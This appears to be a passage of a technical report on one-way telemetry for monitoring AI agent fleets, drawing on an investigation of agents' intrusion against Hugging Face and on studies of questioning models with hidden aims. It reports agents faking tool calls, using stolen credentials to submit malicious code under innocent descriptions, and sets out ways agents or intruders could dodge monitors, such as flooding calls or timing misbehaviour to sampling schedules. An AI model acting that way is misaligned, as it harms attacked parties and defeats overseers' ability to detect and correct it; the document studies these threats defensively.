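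The investigators had no direct access to OpenAI's systems and couldn't query the main model involved, which OpenAI had deactivated. They requested data from OpenAI's staff rather than from the agents, and spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. Their experience is therefore evidence about the value of asking people for more records, but it provides little evidence about the value of questioning a model.

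OpenAI gave the investigators about 80 transcripts on their first visit, from 29 to 31 July. They asked for more and received about 200 more, along with the contents of the message board. OpenAI had selected the transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's web address. To find out how complete this set was, the investigators took a random sample of messages from the board and looked for the agents that had written them. They could trace only three of the 15 messages about the attack. In a larger check, OpenAI estimated that the set covered roughly 30% of the attack activity.

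This is the strongest evidence here against relying on triggers. The people who chose those keywords already knew that an attack had happened and which company it had targeted, which is more than anyone writing triggers before an incident knows, but they missed about 70% of the activity. OpenAI may not have intended its first selection to be complete, but it could correct that selection afterwards, which the exporter's designers couldn't do with theirs.

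The investigators returned on 5 and 6 August to clarify how OpenAI had assembled the data and to continue their analysis. They visited again on 15 and 16 August, when OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts found by a simpler search for the message board's name, bringing the total to about 1,300. The investigators repeated their check with 100 random messages. They found the exact action that had produced 93 of them and the likely author of six more.

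With the fuller set, they could now work out the order of events in the agents' large joint projects, and they learned that agents had faked some of the tool calls in the transcripts. They also discovered that "PHASEONE" in the agents' messages, which they had taken for a stage of a project, usually referred to a particular agent.

If OpenAI had already sent every agent's transcript to an archive on the monitor's side, the investigators could have run the second search themselves instead of waiting two weeks. With a complete archive, investigators can search for many things they would otherwise have to request. But they would still have needed the staff who explained how the systems worked. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* lists other things METR wants investigators to have, including the ability to run the models involved and to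 search their training data, neither of which ordinary telemetry would provide.

Even the fuller set of transcripts had gaps. Recent parts of the transcripts disappeared when the agents' containers reset, and some transcripts seemed to end early. METR estimates that the set covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board. Some agents also communicated elsewhere, for example by sharing files on an outside service. At least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, contained faked tool calls. The investigators found only small tests that were easy to spot, but they could not rule out subtler cases.

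The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions, which created a surprising amount of work. OpenAI said it couldn't reconstruct the missing times in the time available, so the investigators estimated them from moments when an agent happened to see the time, for example by running a command that displays the date. They checked their method against exact times that OpenAI retrieved for 20 tool calls. An 8-byte timestamp on every tool call would add less than 1 kB a second to the example's telemetry. Small fields like this are worth sending even if nobody can think of a use for them.

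### The cost of reading

The investigators' main difficulty with the fuller set was its size. The message board alone held over 70,000 messages and files, and many of the transcripts were several million tokens long. If the average was 5 million, the 1,300 transcripts contained 6.5 billion tokens, or 26 GB of text. A gigabit link can carry that in under four minutes, but a person reading 300 words a minute would need about 135 years of full-time work to read it.

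They therefore gave most of the reading to AI agents based on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, using roughly $400,000 in API credits that OpenAI provided free. OpenAI also raised their rate limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. At the higher rate, one pass through 6.5 billion tokens would take 16 minutes.

The analysis was fast but unreliable. One agent missed a lot of data when making a chart, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages, often without highlighting the most important findings, so the investigators couldn't check everything. They also found that GPT-5.6 Sol tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about. When one of those agents used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under an innocent description, the analysis didn't make clear that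 this was deceptive.

GPT-5.6 Sol also accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack. The investigators didn't catch it lying, but they could not rule out that it had misled them. A layered summary written by a model at the exporter would have the same weakness, and a one-way monitor might not have the original transcript to check it against.

A monitor that receives everything faces this reading cost every day. Suppose an AI monitor costs $1 per million tokens to run.

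| Record | Tokens a day | Cost of reading everything once |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' text | 4.3 billion | $4,300 |
| Tool outputs | 43 billion | $43,000 |
| Files read | 360 billion | $360,000 |

The price is hypothetical, and many files aren't text, but the proportions matter more than the totals. Reading all the files once would cost nearly as much each day as the whole METR investigation. A sensible monitor would read the agents' text, search the tool outputs with ordinary software, and open files only when the text pointed to them. It would work much like a monitor that requests context, except that it would request it from its own archive.

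### Storage and privacy

A thirty-day archive of text, tool outputs, files and disk changes comes to 121 TB and would cost about $2,400 a month to store, assuming $20 per terabyte a month. Storing thirty days of activations from all layers would cost $10.7 million a month, even if a link could carry them.

Automatically deleting records after 30 days may be too soon. The agents set up their main message board on 8 July, and OpenAI handed over the fuller set of transcripts 38 days later. The earliest records would have been deleted on 7 August unless someone had suspended deletion. But a longer limit means the monitor holds more private material for longer.

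That material would include every document that users gave the agents and any passwords and keys that the agents came across. In the Hugging Face incident, agents found working credentials and posted them on the message board, so anyone with a full copy of the board could have read them. A diode does not protect data that have already crossed it. In the example, an intruder who copied one day's records would get 4 TB if the exporter sent everything, and 6.8 GB if the monitor requested context for 100 incidents.

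The exporter can remove sensitive details before sending, but this is another guess about what the monitor won't need. If the exporter blanks out every password, the monitor can't tell whether two agents used the same stolen one. Replacing each password with a code computed from it and a secret key would let the monitor spot the match without revealing the password. Names and business documents are harder to disguise, because the monitor often needs to judge their meaning.

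A second copy also complicates deletion. If a user asks the company to erase their data, the exporter can send a deletion notice across the diode, but the monitor can't send confirmation back across it that the data was deleted. Someone on the monitor's side has to check and report back by other means.

Encryption can limit who reads the archive without reducing what it contains. The exporter could encrypt each agent's files with a new key every hour, then encrypt those keys so that only a custodian on the monitor's side can decrypt them. To examine agent 612's files from 14:00 to 15:00, an investigator would give the custodian a reason and receive that one key. The request never reaches the watched system, so it needs no return path. A thief who copied the archive couldn't read the files.

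However, investigators can't search locked records. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI found most of the missing transcripts only because it could search the full text of everything its agents had done. An operator would do better to leave the text and tool calls readable and lock only the files and disk changes, which hold most of the users' private material and make up about 95% of the volume.

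## Changing what is collected without sending configuration

The transcripts that METR's investigators received lacked exact times, and nobody could add them afterward, but an operator who learns from such an incident will want exact times in future records. On a two-way network, the monitor's staff can change the exporter's settings within a minute. Behind a diode, someone on the watched system's side has to make the change, or the exporter must already have a rule that covers it.

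### How a two-way monitor changes settings

A monitor's staff may want to change which events the exporter records, how much detail it includes, what share of activity it samples, or the thresholds that trigger extra recording. They may also need a new record format, such as one that includes a time for each tool call, or a new encryption key after someone who knew the old one leaves. Even a monitor that receives everything can't add a field the exporter never recorded or change the exporter's key.

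The *Open Agent Management Protocol* (OpAMP), from the open-source telemetry project OpenTelemetry, specifies one way to make these changes remotely. The "agents" in its name are programs that collect and send data, not AI agents. For example, if the monitor's staff want complete tool outputs from AI agents 600 to 650, they edit a configuration on an OpAMP server. If the exporter keeps a WebSocket connection open, the server sends the new configuration at once. If the exporter uses ordinary web requests, the server can send it only after the next request, which by default comes within 30 seconds.

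The exporter merges the new configuration with its local settings and reports the result, called the effective configuration, because the local settings may have overridden part of the request. The server can also send new software and replace the certificates that the exporter uses to identify itself. The exporter must test new connection settings by connecting to the server before it accepts them, so that a typo doesn't cut it off.

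Remote management is attractive because operators can have a great many programs to manage. According to CNCF's *Operating OpenTelemetry at scale with OpAMP* (2026), an operator whose collectors run inside embedded devices may have to manage millions of them.

A program can also fetch its sampling rates from a central server. In one example from OpenTelemetry's *Tracing SDK*, a website traces 10% of requests for product pages, every request for administrative pages and no requests for its own measurements. *Sampling*, from the documentation for the tracing system Jaeger, describes a server that counts the traces it receives and recalculates the rates to meet a target number of traces per second.

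If the server is on the monitor's side of a diode, the program never gets these rates. OpenTelemetry's remote sampler uses an initial setting until its first successful fetch, so behind a diode that setting is permanent, and a low one would be a serious mistake. Jaeger's server gives out a rate of 0.1% if nobody has configured it. If a failure happens three times a day, an exporter stuck at that rate would capture it about once every 11 months.

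### Five substitutes

The times in this table are rough assumptions, since they depend on the organisation.

| Substitute | Who controls the settings | Time to make a change | How the monitor confirms it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generous fixed defaults | The exporter's designers | No change after installation | The detail appears in the records |
| Self-adjusting rules | The designers, although the agents' activity can set off a change | Seconds | The exporter reports its current settings |
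| Schedule loaded in advance | Whoever writes the schedule | None for planned changes; others need a release or visit | The reported settings change on time |
| Release installed by the operator | The watched system's operator, after a review | One day if urgent, two weeks if routine | The exporter reports the new version |
| Visit in person | The visitor, if the operator lets them in | Hours to days | The visitor inspects the machine and the monitor receives the new version |

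Generous defaults make most changes unnecessary. On average, the 1,000 agents' text, tool outputs, files and disk changes fit easily on a gigabit link, so the exporter can send all of them from the first day. The defaults should also cover events nobody has thought of. OpenTelemetry is developing a sampler that checks a list of rules in order, applies the first match, and drops anything that no rule matches. An exporter that worked this way and had rules only for the agents' original tools would send nothing about a browser tool added six months after installation. A final rule that records everything unrecognised would prevent this.

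Self-adjusting rules let the exporter respond without instructions. For example, it could record an agent in full for two hours after the gateway refuses one of its tool calls. The exporter could also do Jaeger's rate calculation itself, because it can count what it sends. If it aims to send full detail for ten tool calls a second and the 1,000 agents normally make 100, it samples 10% of them. If agent 612 then makes another 900 harmless calls a second, the chance that any call, including a deletion, is recorded in detail falls to 1%. A separate target for each agent would protect the other agents' records but still let agent 612 hide its own actions. It is safer to always send full detail for deletions and other risky calls.

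A schedule suits recordings that are too large to send all the time. The exporter could send one layer of activations for 20 agents each hour, then move on to the next 20, and cover all 1,000 agents in 50 hours. This would add 33 MB a second to the 47 MB already on the link. However, an agent that obtained the schedule could wait to misbehave until the exporter wasn't recording its activations. The exporter could instead pick 20 agents at random each hour, so there would be no list to steal, but the monitor couldn't tell whether an intruder had rigged the choice. The schedule also needs a rule for what happens when it runs out. If the exporter then switched to the most detailed settings the link can carry, forgetting to renew the schedule would waste bandwidth but wouldn't lose records.

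For unplanned changes, the monitor's staff can ask for a release. They describe the change by email or on paper, reviewers check and sign it, and the operator tests it on a spare exporter before installing it. Testing is worthwhile because settings are easy to get wrong. The engineers on Deep Space 1 had to correct their alarm limits many times. If each round of correction took two weeks, ten rounds would take 20 weeks.

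If an outside auditor runs the monitor, the operator who installs its releases works for the organisation being monitored and may have reasons to delay. The auditor can see that the version number hasn't changed but can't force the operator to act. A contract could set a deadline for installing each release and make a missed deadline grounds for a visit.

Visits are also useful for installing keys or repairing an exporter that a bad release has broken. They would be impractical for the largest fleets, since spending ten minutes on each of a million collectors would take one person over 80 years of full-time work. A group of AI agents may have only a few exporters, so visits are a realistic option. A visitor's laptop or memory stick could bring in malware from the monitor's side, so it would be better for the visitor to bring only a signed file and load it from a computer that never leaves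 the site.

### Streams that describe themselves

However the record format changes, the receiver needs the new layout before it can interpret the records. The IPFIX standard sends the layout in templates within the stream. Over TCP, the exporter can send each template once because TCP retransmits lost data. Over UDP, the standard requires the exporter to re-send every active template at regular intervals because, as Claise explains, UDP can't deliver them reliably. Re-sending also suits a diode, where the receiver can't request a template it missed.

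The exporter should send several copies of a new template before any records that use it. If every copy is lost, the receiver can store the records for a while and decode them when another copy arrives. The receiver can work out which records a template applies to by comparing the export times in the messages, so its own clock doesn't matter.

*IPFIX Implementation Guidelines* (Boschi, 2008) recommends a default of re-sending templates every ten minutes, and suggests that an exporter may also re-send them after every 20 data packets. At 1,400 bytes a packet, the agents' text fills 20 packets about seven times a second. If the templates total 200 bytes, re-sending them every 20 packets adds 0.7% to the data. Re-sending them every ten minutes adds almost nothing, but a receiver that has just missed them might have to store 120 MB of text before it could read any.

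Sending templates too often can also keep an exporter from ever sending data. Boschi describes an exporter that has to re-send its templates every two packets but needs more than two packets to hold them, so the next set is due by the time it finishes the current one.

The two sides also have to agree on how long a template stays valid. An exporter that re-sends templates once a day and a collector that discards them after an hour could both follow the standard but fail to work together. *IPFIX/PSAMP Configuration Data Model* (Muenz, 2012) sets defaults of ten minutes between copies and a lifetime of 30 minutes. With those settings, a collector could discard every template during a 30-minute break in the link, then have to wait for new copies before it could read anything. Templates are small, and investigators may need them to read old records, so a monitor should keep all of them.

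Keeping old templates is safe only if the exporter never reuses their numbers. The standard lets an exporter using UDP reuse a number for a new template after waiting at least three re-send intervals. If the receiver misses the new template, it will read the new records with the old layout. It might then report the number of bytes an agent deleted as the number of files it deleted, and the sequence numbers would not show the mistake.

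### Announcing versions and keys

The exporter can send its settings the same way it sends its templates. It numbers each configuration, includes the number in every packet, and sends the full configuration once a minute. A 4-byte number would add 0.3% to the size of the agents' text. Before a change, the exporter could send a notice that configuration 18 will start at a particular packet.

The monitor needs to know the sampling rate to interpret counts correctly. Suppose the exporter samples 5% of tool calls and the monitor receives records of 40 deletions a day, from which it estimates that the agents make 800. If a release raises the rate to 10%, the monitor will receive about 80 records a day, even though the agents are behaving as before. A monitor that doesn't know about the new rate will double its estimate to 1,600 and may raise a false alarm.

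An IPFIX exporter can already report its sampling and filtering settings, but Muenz notes that it typically does so only when they change. Across a diode, the exporter should also repeat the report at regular intervals, because a single lost packet could otherwise leave the monitor working from the old settings until the next change.

These announcements serve the same purpose as OpAMP's effective configuration, and both depend on an honest exporter. An intruder could announce version 18 and keep running version 17. To check which settings are running, a test agent could delete a dummy directory at a time known only to the monitor's staff and the person running the test. If version 18 is supposed to list a directory's contents before a deletion, the monitor should receive the list. An intruder who doesn't know when the test will happen has to run the new settings all the time to be sure of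 passing it.

Changing keys is harder. OpAMP lets the server send the exporter a new certificate and its private key. The IPFIX configuration model, by design, does not allow keys or certificates to be uploaded through it, so an administrator has to install them beforehand. The usual encrypted connections also require each side to check the other's certificate, which takes an exchange of messages that a diode blocks.

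The exporter can still change its own key. It generates a new random key and encrypts it with the monitor's public key, so that only the monitor can read it. It then signs the result, sends several copies, and specifies the packet at which the new key takes effect. If the monitor misses all of these copies, it stores the packets it can't read until another copy arrives. With one copy a minute, it would have to store about 12 MB of the agents' text.

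This gives some protection that forward-secure logs do not. A new random key shuts out an intruder who copied the old one, provided they no longer control the exporter and did not take its signing key.

The method doesn't help if someone steals the monitor's private key. The thief can read new keys the exporter encrypts until someone tells the exporter to stop, and the monitor can't send that message. The operator could keep a spare public key on the exporter and lock away the matching private key on the monitor's side. Replacing the stolen key would then take a phone call and a few minutes, although the thief could still decrypt any earlier traffic they had copied.

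### What a delay costs

Suppose the monitor's staff discover that agents sometimes destroy files by overwriting them with zeros, but the exporter records only deletions. If this happens three times a day, the expected number of cases missed while they wait for a change is

3 × the delay in days.

| Delay before the new setting takes effect | Cases missed |
|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 0.001 |
| 10 minutes | 0.02 |
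| 4 hours | 0.5 |
| 1 day | 3 |
| 2 weeks | 42 |

The monitor will probably miss no cases if the change takes ten minutes, but it will miss 42 if the change takes two weeks to release. If releases go out every two weeks and the change can join the next one, the average wait is a week and the average loss falls to 21 cases. For a failure that happens once a year, the monitor would miss an average of only 0.04 cases even in two weeks, so an urgent release would hardly be worth the trouble.

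These figures leave out the time before anyone recognised the problem. If that took 30 days, the monitor had already missed 90 cases, and the two-week release raised the total to 132. A return path would have captured at most 42, or about a third. For failures like this one, collecting more by default helps more than being able to change the configuration quickly. An exporter that recorded all file changes from the start would have captured all 132 cases, and the staff could have searched the archive as soon as they knew what to look for.

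Quick changes matter more during an attack. If agents are breaking into another company's servers, a monitor that starts collecting extra detail within ten minutes may record the rest of the attack, while a release two weeks later would be too late to capture any of it. A self-adjusting rule could be just as quick, but only if its designers anticipated that kind of attack. An on-site operator with a signed set of emergency settings could switch to them within minutes of a phone call. The monitor would then collect only the extra detail that reviewers had approved beforehand, which may not be quite what the investigators want.

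### Whether a release is a return path

Operator-installed releases are a slow return path, as is an engineer who acts on the monitor's findings. This is the main objection to them, and slowness alone doesn't make them safe. OpenTelemetry calls remote configuration and downloadable software a "significant security risk", because an attacker who controls the server could make an exporter collect a sensitive file and send it elsewhere. The same settings would be just as harmful if an operator installed them two weeks later.

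The usual safeguard is for people to review and sign a release before it reaches the exporter. A signature shows who approved the file and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the file is harmless. It also gives no protection if an attacker on the monitor's side can produce it. OpenTelemetry recommends keeping the signing authority's private key away from the OpAMP server, so that a compromised server can't sign malicious code. The reviewers for a one-way monitor should likewise keep their key on a device that never connects to the monitor. An attacker who controls every program on the monitor's side would then still have to trick a reviewer into signing a harmful release.

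A reviewer can check 20 lines of settings properly, but nobody will be as thorough with a program like lidi and all the outside packages it relies on. Operators should therefore release settings separately from software, and release new software only as often as security fixes require.

The exporter can enforce its own limits in case the reviewers miss something. OpenTelemetry recommends a local list, which remote configuration can't override, of the directories from which a program may collect data. If the password file is outside those directories, a malicious settings release can't make the exporter send it. But some legitimate changes will also fall outside the list, and will have to wait for a visit or a new version of the software.

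Agents can also learn from a release what the monitor has detected. If the exporter starts recording overwritten files a week after agent 612 overwrote some, an agent that can read the settings may work out why and choose another method. The operator should keep the settings where agents can't read them. Releasing several changes at once, on fixed dates, would also make it harder for agents to connect a new setting to a particular incident.

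With these precautions, releases are much safer than a live connection, though they are still a return path. An intruder who takes over an OpAMP server can try a configuration, see how the exporter responds, and adjust it within seconds. An intruder limited to releases gets 26 attempts a year, and a person reads each one. That protection depends on keeping the number small, because reviewers who had to approve 100 changes a day would soon stop reading them carefully. Staff who often need changes within minutes would do better with a channel that accepts only requests from a fixed menu.

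## Losing the ability to question the monitored model

A fixed menu of requests can cover most changes to an exporter's settings, but it works less well for questions to an agent, because a free-text question can carry almost anything back to the watched system. An operator who allows other requests may therefore still refuse to allow questions. The resulting loss depends on what the agent's answers could add to the records.

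A question might uncover a hidden aim. If a secret instruction led agent 612 to delete the directory, a monitor that receives the agent's full context can read that instruction. But if the agent acquired the aim in training, no record contains it, and the monitor has to infer it from behaviour or ask. Questions can also reveal the reason for an ambiguous act, and follow-up questions can expose inconsistencies. If the agent first answers that a user requested the deletion and later that it needed the disk space, the monitor can conclude that at least one answer is false or incomplete, even without other evidence.

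METR's investigators couldn't question the main model in the Hugging Face attack, so the evidence comes from experiments, mostly on models that researchers had instructed or trained to hide something.

### Three questions for a suspect agent

In *Moderation by Interrogation*, Al-Lawati, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a short interview can expose agents with hidden aims on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Their system, Bot-Mod, considers five explanations for a post or comment: genuine participation, disguised promotion, political or ideological advocacy, coaxing secrets out of other agents, and spam.

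A language model called the moderator first reads the post and gives each explanation a starting probability. Bot-Mod then asks the agent up to three questions, each based on a technique for interviewing people. The first is an unexpected question about process, such as how the agent chose where to post. The second asks for details that someone could check, such as the links the agent has shared. The third makes a confident claim about the agent's aim and invites a correction. Bot-Mod picks each question at random from four versions, so the agent can't prepare for the exact wording.

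The moderator doesn't judge whether an answer sounds honest. Bot-Mod gives it each of the five aims in turn, as if it were the agent, and measures how probable it finds the agent's actual answer in that role. The probability of aim *t* after answer *k* is

*P*ₖ(*t*) ∝ *P*ₖ₋₁(*t*) × exp(β[*ℓ*ₖ(*t*) − *μ*(*t*)]).

Here *ℓ*ₖ(*t*) is the average log-probability of each token in the answer, and *μ*(*t*) is the same average for typical answers to that kind of question. Subtracting *μ*(*t*) stops a role from gaining an advantage just by making every answer look likely. The constant β, which Al-Lawati and colleagues set to 15.4 using training data, controls how much weight an answer gets.

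Suppose that, based on the post, the agent has a 20% chance of promoting something and an 80% chance of participating genuinely. If its first answer fits promotion better by 0.1 per token, the odds of promotion are multiplied by exp(1.54), or about 4.7, which raises the probability to 54%. Two more answers like that would raise it to 96%. Bot-Mod stops early if the probability that the agent is malicious, or that it is genuine, reaches 98%. It flags the agent if the combined probability of the four malicious aims is at least 50%.

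The researchers built a dataset, MOLT-INTENT, to test this. GPT-5 wrote instructions for agents with genuine or hidden aims, and GPT-5.1 checked that the instructions matched the intended aim. Three small models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, then wrote the posts and comments and answered the questions. The main test had 1,890 items from the seven communities used for training, and a second test had 2,196 items from six other communities.

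An F1 score combines the share of malicious agents that a method catches with the share of its flags that are correct. The composite F1 score used here also rewards naming the right aim:

composite F1 = (F1 for malicious or not)⁰·⁷ × (F1 for the type of aim)⁰·³.

Bot-Mod scored 0.736 on the main test, 22% above the best competing method, and 0.684 on the unfamiliar communities, 14% above. The table shows how much the answers contributed on the main test.

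| Method | Composite F1, content alone | Composite F1, with answers | False positives, content alone | False positives, with answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderator gives a verdict directly (zero-shot) | 0.601 | 0.665 | 5.5% | 15.8% |
| Moderator reasons step by step first | 0.508 | 0.599 | 6.1% | 23.9% |
| Moderator criticises and revises its verdict | 0.426 | 0.386 | 18.5% | 69.1% |
| Bot-Mod | 0.610 | 0.736 | 6.6% | 9.1% |

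The answers improved three of the four methods but also raised the moderator's false-positive rate, which nearly tripled when it simply read the answers and gave a verdict. Bot-Mod's way of scoring the answers avoided most of that increase.

The choice of questions mattered too. With random questions, the composite score was 0.637, not much better than with no questions. Leaving out the request for checkable details made little difference, perhaps because Bot-Mod never checked them. A monitor with complete telemetry could look up the links and might get more from that question.

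In another test, the researchers told malicious agents to act benignly if a moderator questioned them. Bot-Mod then caught 70.6% of them, up from 67.2%, while a moderator that judged the same answers directly caught 52.6%, down from 63.9%. Al-Lawati and colleagues explain that an agent abruptly claiming innocence doesn't answer as a genuine participant would. But this was crude evasion, and a model trained against Bot-Mod might escape detection more often.

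The main limit is that questioning was compared only with reading posts and comments, not with reading full reasoning traces. The hidden aims were in the agents' instructions, which the moderator never saw but complete telemetry would include. Questions also helped more when there was less to read, adding 0.177 to the composite score for comments and 0.085 for posts, which were more than twice as long. A monitor that already has the agent's instructions, reasoning and tool calls would probably gain less from asking questions.

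More than 40% of the items in the main test came from malicious agents. If only one of the 1,000 agents in the running example were malicious, questioning all of them at the same error rates would have about a two-in-three chance of catching it and would flag about 91 innocent agents.

### When the answer itself is a lie

An agent can also stick to a false story. In *How to Catch an AI Liar*, Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues (2023) got GPT-3.5 to lie and then asked follow-up questions. It reaffirmed the lie in more than 80% of cases. They therefore introduced a less direct method, in which the questions are unrelated to the suspected lie.

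The researchers wrote 48 yes-or-no questions, of which 24 concerned lying, ten were factual, and 14 were ambiguous, including one in an invented language. A simple statistical classifier learned which patterns of answers tend to follow a lie. It doesn't require the truth about the disputed fact, so it would suit a monitor that can't check whether agent 612's files were temporary. The researchers trained it only on GPT-3.5 lying about factual questions, but it also worked on other models and on lies told in a simulated sales conversation, though they didn't fully understand why. The models were also far weaker than current ones, so the result may not carry over.

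The method needs control of the conversation. After each answer, the researchers reset the model to the point just after the suspected lie, so no answer could influence the next. Resetting a live agent 48 times would interrupt its work, but resetting a copy is easy.

In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) also use follow-up questions, but they supply the answers themselves instead of letting the model choose. After each tool call, they ask whether the agent did anything the user hadn't requested. They answer once with "Yes" and once with "No", and a probe compares the model's internal activity in the two cases.

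They trained the probes on 163,016 transcripts and tested them on agents that pursued a hidden side task alongside ordinary work. Their measure, AUROC, is the chance that a probe gives a randomly chosen bad step a higher score than a randomly chosen good one. In one set of tests the best probes reached 98.7%, compared with 97.7% for the best monitor that read only the agent's actions. The difference was larger at a 1% false positive rate, where the best probe on the largest Qwen model they tested caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps after the side task began than a monitor based on Kimi K3 did. As with Bot-Mod, the competing monitors couldn't see the agents' reasoning.

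A separate experiment tested for goals that no record would contain, using eight versions of a Qwen model that had earlier been trained to have a hidden goal and deny it. One version's false denial can be identical to another version's honest one, so a monitor can't tell them apart by reading. A probe distinguished false denials from honest ones with an AUROC above 90% for five of the eight versions. For the other three it was 83%, 81% and 63%.

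The model's own probability of answering "Yes" rather than "No" did about as well as the probe, with a median of 91.3% compared with 90.8%. This is useful for a one-way monitor, because the exporter could send that probability as a single number for each question.

Both measures can fail in some contexts. One version of the model promoted a fictional cloud company, but only to users whom its instructions identified as enterprise customers. At a threshold that gave 2% false positives, the probe caught 94% of its false denials to those customers and only 2% of its denials to free users. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the character the model presents to free users may "believe" it has no such goal. If so, questioning the model can reveal the hidden aim only in contexts where that aim is active.

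### Auditing agents that interview models

An auditing agent is a language model that questions another model, reads the answers and decides what to ask next. This kind of interrogation depends most on a return path. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested auditing agents on 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country. The researchers had also trained the models not to admit to these behaviours.

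The auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, could write 25,000 tokens during each investigation and then make ten guesses. It succeeded if any guess matched the hidden behaviour.

| What the auditor had | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 35.5% |
| Conversation and existing transcripts from Petri, another auditing program | 30.9% |
| Conversation and many responses whose opening words the tool had supplied | 51.6% |
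| Conversation and many messages that the model had written in the user's place | 53.2% |
| Conversation and many continuations of plain text | 58.0% |

The best three tools use another model to generate varied prompts, run the target on all of them, and return the results to the auditor, rather than holding a conversation with the target. They also change the format of the target's input, which a live agent's chat interface may not allow. A copy of the model would therefore be more useful for this work than access to the live agent.

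The gains came mostly from models that had learned their behaviour by reading documents about it, and largely disappeared for models trained on demonstrations and then explicitly penalised for confessing. Sheshadri and colleagues could check every guess because they had chosen the hidden behaviours. An auditor with ten guesses about a real model would have to find out which, if any, was right.

The usefulness of the Petri transcripts depends heavily on what the designer expects to find. With the transcripts, the auditor identified models that defer too readily to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 without them. But it recognised the behaviour concerning animal welfare in only 37 of 64 runs, compared with 60 without them. Petri's standard scenarios mostly concern high-stakes sabotage, and they can miss other problems or distract from them.

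*Audit tools of the trade* (2026) studies another influence on these interviews, the background material that the auditor receives. In its experiments, Petri audits coding agents with different resources, including transcripts of the target on a related test or just a summary of that test. The paper measures changes in the scores for harmful compliance, cheating on impossible tasks and giving in to pressure from users, and reports that results can be sensitive to this context. A one-way monitor has plenty of suitable transcripts in its archive, but it still needs a model that it can question.

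### Fixed questions from the exporter

Apart from the auditing agents, these experiments used questions the researchers had written beforehand. A one-way system can also use prewritten questions. The designers store them on the exporter, which sends them to the model after every task and transmits the answers with the other telemetry.

The exporter should keep its questions out of the agent's continuing conversation. When a task ends, it can copy the agent's context, add a question to the copy, record the answer and discard the copy. Pacchiardi and colleagues reset the conversation 48 times, and the exporter can do the same by making 48 copies.

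Bot-Mod would need very little change to work without a return path. Its questions come from a fixed bank of 12, and the moderator can score the answers on the monitor's side. Bot-Mod needs a return path only to stop early. It asked an average of 2.85 questions out of a possible three, so always asking all three would mean only about 5% more questions.

Suppose each of the 1,000 agents finishes a task every ten minutes and gives three 200-token answers each time. That comes to 144,000 interviews and 346 MB of text a day, or 2% of what the agents already write. The link can carry this easily. The larger burden is computation, because the model has to process the agent's context before it can answer. The exporter can avoid most of this computation if it can reuse the calculations the model has already made for the live agent.

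Templates can make the questions more specific. When an agent deletes a directory, the exporter could insert the directory's name and ask who requested the deletion, whether another copy exists, and how the agent knows. This would cover agent 612, but only because the designers had thought of deletions. It wouldn't help if the monitor detected two days later that agents 340 and 612 had given different accounts of the same project. Someone would have to write a new question and add it to the next release.

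Because the questions are fixed, an intruder who controls the exporter can also read the question bank and replace honest answers with prepared ones. The random choice in Bot-Mod makes this slightly harder, but three techniques with four versions each allow only 64 combinations, and an intruder could prepare for all of them. The answers are therefore better evidence about an agent that controls only its own conversation than about a compromised exporter.

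### Self-reports trained into the model

A developer can also try to make the answers more honest. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) trained GPT-4.1 to admit factual mistakes and then tested whether it would also admit to hidden objectives.

The training set contained 770 examples built from 385 school-level questions, each used once with a correct answer and once with a false one. In every example, the user asks whether the answer was true, and the model replies honestly. The training taught GPT-4.1 to produce some of the false answers as well as the admissions. When the researchers trained it only on the admissions, the model revealed no details of its hidden objectives, and on two tasks it became much less able to report that it had one.

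The trained model received secret instructions in four long test tasks. In one, it had to plan a day trip while sharing the user's location with an outside email address. In another, it acted as a tutor and tried to obtain the user's email address. The instructions also told it to keep the objective confidential.

The original GPT-4.1 never admitted to having a hidden objective, so its F1 score for detection was 0, while the trained model scored 0.98. The trained model also revealed 28% to 100% of the objective's details, depending on the task, while the original revealed none. On three of the four tasks, the trained model did just as well when the researchers gave it an innocent-sounding decoy objective to mention instead.

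Starting with a multiple-choice question and moving to open ones worked better than immediately asking the model what its secret objective was. Asking whether it had done harm was less effective, partly because some objectives, such as always booking an expensive airline, weren't obviously harmful.

For example, a model would have an F1 score of 0.98 in tests with equal numbers of honest and deceptive agents if it admitted 97% of its hidden objectives and wrongly admitted one in 1% of honest cases. An admission would then multiply the odds of a hidden objective by 97. If one agent in 1,000 had such an objective, an admission would raise the probability from 0.1% to about 9%, which is a good reason to examine the agent's records but is not proof. A denial would divide the odds by 33. A denial from the original GPT-4.1 would provide no evidence, because that model always denied having an objective.

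The hidden objectives were in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation, so a monitor with complete context could read them without questioning the model. Li and colleagues warn that the results may not apply to objectives acquired through training, which don't appear in the records. Questioning also requires the model to be able to put its aim into words, and training can produce a habit that the model can't describe.

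The training also made the watched model less likely to obey its system prompt when a user's instruction conflicted with it. The original model obeyed the system prompt 72% of the time and the trained model 61%, which is worrying for agents that rely on standing instructions for safety. The training didn't make the model less likely to carry out its hidden objective either, so it helps only if somebody questions the model. In a one-way system, the exporter would have to do that.

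### Questioning a replica

A monitor can ask new questions without sending anything to the watched system by running its own copy of the model. If an agent deleted a directory, for example, the monitor can load the recorded context up to the deletion into the copy and ask why it did so. A language model generally has no memory of a conversation beyond its context and the values computed from it, so an exact copy with the same context should answer as the live agent would, apart from random variation and small numerical differences.

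The monitor can also do things with a copy that it can't do with a working agent. It can ask the same question 50 times, change one detail, read the copy's internal activity, or choose the opening words of its answer. When Li and colleagues made Claude Sonnet 4 begin its answer as if revealing a secret objective, it disclosed all the details on every task. When they added a decoy, disclosure of the true objective fell by 40 to 48% on three of the four tasks, and the model mentioned the decoy in nearly every trial. An agent that writes a cover story into its own context could mislead its copy in the same way.

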